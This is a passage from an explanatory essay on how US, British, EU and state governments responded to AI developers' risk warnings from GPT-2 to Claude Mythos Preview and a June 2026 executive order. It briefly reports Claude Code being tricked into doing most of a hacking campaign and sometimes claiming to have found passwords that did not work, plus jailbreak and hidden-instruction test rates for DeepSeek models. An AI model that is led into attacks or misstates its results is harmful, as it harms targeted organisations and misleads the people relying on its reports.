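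This sort of monitoring can catch amateurs, but intelligence agencies don't discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and said that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output, and the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI treated the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model in November, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This could mean that the model was never very dangerous, that the delay gave people time to prepare,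 or that nobody noticed the misuse. The monitoring couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

François Chollet, creator of the widely used AI software library Keras, and others called GPT-2's launch a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Many language researchers agreed. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) summarised their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret to make it seem special.

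Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, thought the complaint overlooked how OpenAI had drawn public attention to the risk. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier model, but he had been warning about misuse for some time, and people outside the field took notice only once OpenAI showed them what the technology could do.

He was less sure that withholding the model would help. He estimated that another organisation could train a copy within a few months for about $100,000, a cost that would stop students and small companies but not a government planning to interfere in an election. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar objection. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

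EFF, the civil liberties group that had built the code-breaking machine in 1998, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model.

OpenAI's staff gave two reasons for the decision. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. Jack Clark, the policy director, said that if researchers eventually built something truly dangerous, they would need examples of how to handle it, and that OpenAI was creating one (MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019)).

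The launch did bring OpenAI a lot of attention, and its posts about GPT-2 invited readers to apply for jobs. OpenAI was not yet selling its models, so it lost no sales by the delay, which was therefore only weak evidence of sincerity. But Clark's reason doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, since a rehearsal makes more sense with a fairly harmless model, though it would have been more candid to call the delay a rehearsal from the start. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

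### What Congress did about machine-written text

OpenAI had asked governments to monitor the spread and abilities of AI more systematically, but had not asked for restrictions. Clark testified before the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019, at a hearing mainly about deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI). The hearing came a day after a fake video of Facebook's chief executive spread on Instagram, according to PBS NewsHour's *‘Deepfakes,’ manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019).

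Clark told the committee about GPT-2 and its staged release. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) suspected that Congress would eventually want to consider large-scale regulation, but recommended focusing for now on giving people better information. He also warned that AI's abilities usually advance faster than governments respond.

Congress did roughly what he suggested. On 20 December President Trump signed a defence bill that required the director of national intelligence to report on how foreign governments might use deepfakes and "machine-generated text". It also authorised up to $5 million in prizes for technology that detects manipulated media (WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019)). The definition of machine-generated text in U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense* covers any text that machine learning produces to resemble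 ordinary writing, including GPT-2's output. A year later, U.S. Congress' *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) directed the National Science Foundation to support research on deepfakes and comparable techniques.

GPT-2 may well be the reason the 2019 law mentions text, since the public debate that year was about video. But the law only required intelligence officials to report and placed no duties on developers. The full model had already been public since November.

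### A request for licences

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave the next round of warnings a much larger audience. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording of a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written (Fortune (2023)).

Altman told the senators that he would set up an agency to license AI work above "a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take those licences away. His written testimony asked the government only to consider "licensing or registration requirements", according to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*. Registration would be level 3 on the scale of government responses and licensing level 4, so a senator could have agreed with the written testimony and voted only for registration,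 a weaker measure than the one Altman proposed aloud.

The senators liked Altman. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes Blumenthal telling reporters afterwards, "Sam Altman is night and day compared to other CEOs." Senators of both parties, including Lindsey Graham and Cory Booker, supported a federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, also testified at the hearing, which is transcribed in full in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. Fortune saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress never created the agency.

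Two weeks later, on 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)). The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is more plausible for the executives than for the professors, many of whom had nothing to sell.

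Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter with the comment "The government is looking very carefully at this," according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In October, he wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023) in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at his Bletchley Park summit on 1 November included a similar phrase.

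In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak also announced a government institute to test new models, but he did not want legislation. He asked how anyone could write laws for "something we don't yet fully understand" (Computer Weekly). His interest began before the statement. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) shows that he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement's release, and his government had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. The statement probably gave him a reason to make AI safety a personal cause, at a time when he also wanted Britain to lead in something.

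### Executive Order 14110

The American response began with voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. They agreed to test models before release and to share information about risks. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made part of this compulsory. Companies training sufficiently large models had to tell the government about the training, their protections against theft of the finished model, and the results of their safety tests.

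The order measured size by the amount of computation used in training and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. One of the best AI chips of 2023 could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a large training run might achieve 40%. With 25,000 of these chips, reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. Probably no model in existence had used that much. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

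Computation is a convenient trigger for a report because it is easy to count before anyone knows what a model can do. But it is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model with better training can be more capable than a larger one.

The dangers listed in the order included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Developers had warned about all of these, so their statements may have influenced the text. Academic researchers and security analysts had warned about them too, and the White House had been meeting the companies' chief executives since before Altman testified. The order contained nothing like the licensing agency Altman had proposed.

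Biden's order also showed that a rule of this kind may not last. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a proposed rule to make the reports quarterly.

### OpenAI in Brussels

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when Altman testified. In June 2023, *Time* published European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the Act. In a September 2022 paper, the company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a category that would have brought heavy obligations. It wanted those obligations to fall on companies that used a model for something risky, such as screening job applicants.

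On the day he met Sunak, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

Altman told the Senate he wanted licences for future models above some level of ability. The company objected to the European draft, which could have imposed duties on the models OpenAI was already selling, whatever their ability. OpenAI may have asked for regulation only where it was unlikely to get any, but a person can also sincerely hold both positions. Still, these were the positions that would have burdened OpenAI least in 2023, and officials who had heard only the Senate testimony would have been misled about what the company would accept.

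The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the largest models to also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that the stricter rules apply to a model if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order.

### California's veto

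California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors, but they would not have needed a licence. The state could have sued if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through, for example, a cyberattack.

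OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make rules of this kind and that California's might drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and got several. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill, though he said it was a tough call. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported it, some of whose employers were lobbying for a veto.

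In August 2024, OpenAI was opposing a bill milder than Altman's own proposal. The company could point out that he had always asked for a federal agency, but Congress had not created one in more than a year.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He didn't dismiss the warnings, and asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead.

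### Biological safeguards and a report that cited them

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had said it would introduce them once a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model and automatic filters that blocked dangerous answers.

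OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, too, called the step a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

No government restricted either product. On the day Anthropic made its announcement, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but representatives had settled the text before they could have read about Opus 4. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, but senators talked mostly about children, musicians and the rights of states. The White House's AI plan of 23 July did include measures on biological security, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The plan came out six days after ChatGPT agent's release, but officials had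 been working on it since the winter, so the timing does not suggest a connection.

The clearest sign of the warnings' influence is in California, where Newsom's academic advisers published their final report on 17 June, less than four weeks after the release of Opus 4. They wrote that the evidence of risk had grown since their March draft, and pointed to the developers' own accounts of what their models could do. Most of these cases lack an official document like this one, which relied on the companies' warnings. The advisers already favoured more disclosure in March, so the new warnings strengthened a recommendation they would have made anyway.

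### New laws in California and New York

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on that report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Besides requiring the summaries of internal risks described earlier, the law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't require audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

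Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that it would require what the leading developers already did. OpenAI did not endorse it and wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. SB 53 turned a field's voluntary practice into law, as Cambridge had done in 1977 when it adopted the gene-splicing guidelines. If developers had published safety frameworks to prevent legislation, they failed in California, though the resulting law was acceptable to them.

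New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The New York law gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier that December, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

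### Accusations of fear-mongering

By then Trump's adviser David Sacks had blamed Anthropic for the state laws. In October 2025 Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and harming start-ups.

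Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said that the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms.

The exemption is a good reply to the complaint about start-ups, because a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would be unlikely to support a law that exempts most of them. It doesn't fully rule out regulatory capture, since a disclosure law is least burdensome for developers that already disclose, and some of Anthropic's large competitors disclosed less. Sacks offered no evidence that the company doubted its own warnings, and Clark had been giving similar warnings since GPT-2, when he had no company of his own to protect.

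The same argument broke out in November, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers were working for the Chinese state. According to the company, they tricked Claude into treating the attacks as legitimate security testing, and it then performed 80–90% of the work. Anthropic also admitted that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

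Senator Chris Murphy responded that AI would destroy people unless Congress made regulating it a priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun thought companies were using dubious studies to scare officials into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released many of its models for anyone to download, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

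His objection has a real basis, since Anthropic published few of the technical details that other security researchers would have needed to confirm the attack. But the hackers used a closed model, so rules against open-source models would not have prevented the attack. Because Anthropic ran the model itself, it could monitor the hackers' accounts and close them. The episode therefore gave Anthropic an example of why customers and governments might prefer a supplier that can monitor its users.

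Officials did little with the report. A House committee asked Amodei to testify, and another Anthropic employee appeared before it in December.

### Officials' own labels

The US and other governments were also calling some AI products dangerous. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones and that anyone could download. Within weeks, Texas, New York, Virginia, the US Navy, and the governments of Australia and Taiwan had banned DeepSeek from official devices. They were mostly worried about what would happen to users' data, which DeepSeek stored in China. Italy's data protection authority went further and blocked the app for the public.

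About eight months later, on 30 September, the Commerce Department's testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A DeepSeek model acting for a user was also about 12 times as likely as the American models to follow instructions that attackers had hidden in an email or web page.

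Unlike most danger labels, this one rested on measured weaknesses. The comparison also suited the US government, which wanted other countries to buy American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a warning against relying on foreign models. No nationwide ban followed. The early bans were based on where DeepSeek came from and where it stored its data. The tests might have justified a restriction on safety grounds, but they didn't lead to one.

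In a contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the president told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

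Governments normally reserve such designations for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for spying or sabotage. The Pentagon did not claim to have found such a threat in Claude, and it had been willing to keep using the model if Anthropic changed the contract. The only warning about the product itself came from Amodei, who said current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He was trying to limit how the government could use the model, and the government punished Anthropic for it.

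### Who was listening

On the scale from 0 to 5, the responses rank as follows.

| Response | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US law on machine-generated text, 2019 | 1 | Intelligence officials had to study the problem |
| Senate on licensing, 2023 | 1 | It held hearings but passed no law |
| Britain after the extinction statement, 2023 | 1 | It set up a testing institute and held a summit |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 2 | Companies signed voluntarily |
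| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 3, then 0 | Trump revoked the duty to report |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 | Developers must document and assess their models |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 0 | It would have been level 3 if Newsom had signed it |
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | 0 federally | California's advisers cited developers' reports, but nobody restricted the models |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | 3 | Large developers must publish and report |
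| Report of AI-run espionage, 2025 | 1 | A House committee took testimony |
| DeepSeek on official devices, 2025 | 5, for officials only | They had to stop using it |
| Supply-chain designation, 2026 | Closest to 5, for government work only | It aimed to remove Anthropic from defence contracts |

In 2023 a developer who warned about AI could expect a sympathetic hearing from the White House, a British prime minister and senators of both parties. By 2025 both governments had largely stopped seeking such warnings. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. That same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American equivalent also dropped "safety" from its name.

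Altman's position on regulation shifted along with his audience's. On 8 May 2025 he returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025)). Senators mainly wanted to know how to stay ahead of China. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, assured him that nobody in the room was proposing European-style approval. Altman still thought that "some policy is good", but said he had become more afraid of it going too far.

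His company had changed as well. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told the committee that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". Fortune (2025) noted that nearly a fifth of OpenAI's employees now worked in sales, and that half of the staff who once studied long-term risks had left by the previous summer. A licensing system was hypothetical for OpenAI in 2023, but by 2025 it would have delayed real products. The reversal could also have been political, since the new administration disliked regulation. The two motives are hard to tell apart because both favored the same change.

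Legislators in California and New York were still receptive, so the binding American rules of 2025 came from the states. In Washington, warnings had to be about national security to get much attention. Tech Brew found that even AI safety groups now tended to argue in those terms. Anthropic's next major warning, about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, concerned computer security, which suited that audience well, but the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain.

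## Claude Mythos Preview and the executive order of June 2026

Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI reporting, but eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, he signed his own order on advanced models. It did not require developers to do anything. Anthropic's warning helped bring about the order, but it probably had most of its effect through private briefings before the public announcement.

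### What Anthropic disclosed and what it withheld

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a way of using it. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that AI models could now find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had found nearly all of its vulnerabilities without human guidance. Anthropic described three cases:

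- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- In FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

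Programmers had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them. Most of the others were still unfixed, and Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) put their share at 99%. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so for many flaws Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the company had written it by April. Until then, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for most of the thousands of flaws it claimed to have found.

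Anthropic also withheld the model from the public. It hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted these organisations to fix their software before then.

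Anthropic promised participants in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. The credits are a weaker costly signal than the same sum in cash would be, because Anthropic set the prices at which participants would spend them. The project was also partly a trial offer to some of the world's largest software buyers, since participants who wanted to continue afterwards would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

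Some security experts and open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it, according to Fortune (2026). But many flaws were still unfixed in April, and a release then would also have let attackers search for them, so caution seems to have been the better choice. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, raised a more lasting objection when he said he was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors".

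### What the British tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

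Each of those exercises tests a single skill. To test something closer to a real attack, the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

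In further results the institute published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better on both simulations (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

| Model | The Last Ones, attempts completed | Cooling Tower, attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
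| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If two models each had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their scores over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version's lead over GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, although its success on Cooling Tower makes that less likely.

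The simulations were also easier than many real targets. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

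### The charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He may have meant that Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities, or that it used real abilities to frighten people into buying protection.

The British tests are evidence against the first reading, because a government laboratory with no product to sell found the model clearly better than earlier ones. The laboratory did not check the thousands of vulnerabilities, so it confirmed that the model was unusually capable, but not everything Anthropic had said about it.

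The results for GPT-5.5 give Altman a better argument. If OpenAI could release a model that matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, perhaps Anthropic had no need to withhold its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* similarly reports that sceptics note GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. But attackers may need time to learn how to use a new tool, and a successful intruder may go unnoticed for months. OpenAI may also have been too relaxed about releasing GPT-5.5.

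Anthropic never claimed that its lead would last. Jack Clark, its policy chief, told a conference that Mythos was not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026). The institute's wider measurements support him. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later performed well above that trend. Because the two models come from competing companies, their results are better evidence of a general advance than one company's announcement.

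Security tests cannot settle the second reading, because it concerns Anthropic's motives. Anthropic did gain attention that advertising could hardly have bought, as the American treasury secretary was discussing its product with the heads of the country's largest banks within hours of the announcement.

### Officials want the model and worry about it

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, met bank chief executives at the Treasury on 7 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with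 major U.S. banks*. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend, but his bank, the only one among Anthropic's named partners, already had the model.

Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers were already in town. Bessent later called the meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. He still described the new model as "a step change" and expected other companies to follow. Financial regulators in countries including Britain and Canada held similar discussions that month.

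The officials reportedly urged the banks to run the model on their own systems to find weaknesses, according to Banking Exchange's *US officials sound alarm over advanced AI cyber risks*.

The Treasury also wanted access to Mythos. By 14 April its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, hoped to get it within days so that his staff could look for flaws, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Anthropic as a supplier, but Fortune reported on 17 April that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was to meet Amodei. At least part of the administration now cared more about getting the model than about the dispute with Anthropic.

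On 21 April, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian agencies, banks and power plants, did not have Mythos Preview, although some other agencies were using it. Soon afterwards, the White House reportedly objected to Anthropic's plan to give the model to more organisations.

If that report is right, officials were asking for both wider and narrower access to the model. A bank or a power company can use the model to find its own flaws before a criminal does, but each additional user creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse the model. Officials could satisfy both concerns only by having a say in who received it, and that became part of the plan they were drafting in May.

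### The signing that fell through

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the draft order would have built on the Commerce Department's existing agreements to test leading developers' models before release. It would have added a classified test of hacking ability and a way to choose early users. Developers could have volunteered a model for up to 90 days before release.

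Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May, with technology executives present. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning without telling the officials responsible for the order. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

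Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary system could turn into licensing in practice, slow American developers and help China overtake them. Trump gave a similar reason in public, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend. Scheduling may have contributed, but it would not explain why Trump criticised the order.

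The industry was divided. OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). A developer that already gave the government early access had little to lose from a voluntary scheme, and might have welcomed one that encouraged its competitors to do the same. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies were trying to catch up, so a delay before each release could have hurt them more. But both men spoke to Trump privately, and they may have objected on principle.

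The delay was a drawback. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had pointed out that developers once released six models within three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to examine at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the Commerce Department's testers had the resources for the longer reviews, though they thought the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

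Other objections concerned the details. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding software flaws, which is normally CISA's job. The source also asked whether a company that had lent its model to the American government for 90 days could share it with allied countries for their own tests.

Some of Trump's supporters thought the draft was too weak. A few days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing compulsory.

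### What the order of 2 June does

Trump signed the order 12 days later. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May. The most important reported change shortened the 90 days to 30 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This addressed the complaint about delay, so the people who had lobbied Trump were probably responsible for it. The Treasury kept its leading role.

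The procedure for new models works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides what result makes something a "covered frontier model". Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, give the deadline for the framework as 1 August.
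2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to selected partners, and the public may have to wait much longer. For example, some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. Under the order, the government would have had access before those partners, probably in February.

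Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for it and avoids telling foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency treats competing developers equally. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials could use the choice of partners to favour some companies, since companies without early access would be less prepared for new attacks.

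Much of the order is about using AI for defence. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs. CISA must help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The attorney general is to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

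The order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a press summary, repeats this and contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down" approach. The May draft contained the same promise, so Sacks was objecting to what the scheme might become rather than to a power it would have created.

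The promise only prevents officials from using that section to require a licence. The order does not change agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export law, as it did ten days later.

The order is a voluntary arrangement, which puts it at level 2 on the scale of government responses. The May draft would also have been level 2, so the lobbying shortened the scheme without changing how much it compelled anyone to do. The bank meeting in April was level 1. The White House's reported objection to wider access was also formally level 1, but its effect was closer to level 4 if Anthropic felt it needed permission to add users.

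A voluntary scheme can still influence developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, read the order as a sign that models with advanced hacking abilities may require closer cooperation between companies and the government. A developer that hopes to sell to federal agencies would have good reason to take part.

### Whether the public warning added anything

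Anthropic warned officials privately before it said anything in public. On 29 March, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that the company was telling top officials Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. The announcement mentioned continuing discussions with the government, and Clark later confirmed that Anthropic had briefed the administration.

These briefings almost certainly led to the bank meeting. The bankers received their invitations at a dinner early that week, so Bessent had little or no time to arrange the meeting in response to the announcement. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of the earlier discussions. Anthropic's warning therefore prompted officials to act, but they would probably have held the meeting even if the company had never published it.

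Bessent had another reason to worry. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks had warned him about the Federal Reserve's payment systems, which they use to send money. Advanced AI models had made the banks more afraid of an outage. This worry was partly about AI, but it concerned a weakness that any sufficiently capable model might exploit, so it could have drawn Bessent into AI policy without Mythos, though perhaps more slowly.

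Bessent's involvement may explain the Treasury's unusual role in the June order. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the department got the clearinghouse because he had become so influential in AI policy after Mythos. That is evidence that the events of April influenced the order, but it doesn't show how much of that influence came from Anthropic's warning and how much from the banks' own fears.

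The idea of giving selected defenders early access links the order more directly to the public announcement. The order describes trusted partners who would use covered models to protect critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's partners were already doing. Officials could have taken the idea from Project Glasswing, which gave them a working example, although Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had also proposed a period of testing before release.

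The public warning mattered more to people who had received no briefing. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics cited Mythos as a threat to the financial system. They complained that the Treasury's deregulation was leaving banks more vulnerable and that the government had cut the number of bank examiners. The letter came a day too late to influence the order, but in it critics used a danger label on an AI model to argue for stricter supervision of a different industry.

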